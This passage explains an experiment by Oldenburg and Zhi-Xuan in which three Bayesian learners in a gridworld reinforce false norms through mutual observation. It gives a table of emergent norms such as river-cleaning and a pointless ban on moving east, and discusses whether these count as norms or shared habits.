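A false norm can become real if enough people act on it. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiment with three learners and no established norms, each learner drew a new set of norms to follow every 15 steps. With 68 candidates, each starting at a probability of 0.05, each learner's first draw averages about three norms, all false at that point.

When one of the three learners tries out a norm, the other two see behavior that fits it and assign it a higher probability. They then become more likely to follow it, which gives the first learner more evidence for it.

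The table shows some of the norms that emerged in 13 runs of 300 steps.

| Norm | Runs |
|---|---|
| Don't move when the river is more than 55% dirty | 8 |
| Egalitarians must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty | 8 |
| Don't move while facing east | 6 |
| Don't step on land that isn't yours | 4 |

(The paper prints these frequencies as percentages, such as 0.61%, but one run in 13 is already 7.7%, so they must be proportions. It also lists the first norm twice, the second time with a lower frequency.)

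The cleaning norm is useful, but the ban on moving while facing east is pointless. The ban on moving when the river is dirty could be harmful, because if the river ever got that dirty and everyone obeyed, nobody could walk over to clean it. Such norms probably persisted because the learners were designed to dislike breaking any norm they believed in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect agents would settle on more beneficial norms if they chose more strategically which ones to follow.

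A higher cutoff would slow this process, since a learner that waits for a posterior of 0.95 doesn't try out norms it considers unlikely. But the higher cutoff might not prevent the process, because the newcomer became that confident in about ten false norms just by watching.

The rules the three learners acquired count as norms under Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's definition, because all three believed in them and tended to comply. Under a definition that requires sanctions, they were only shared habits, because nobody in this experiment punished violations.
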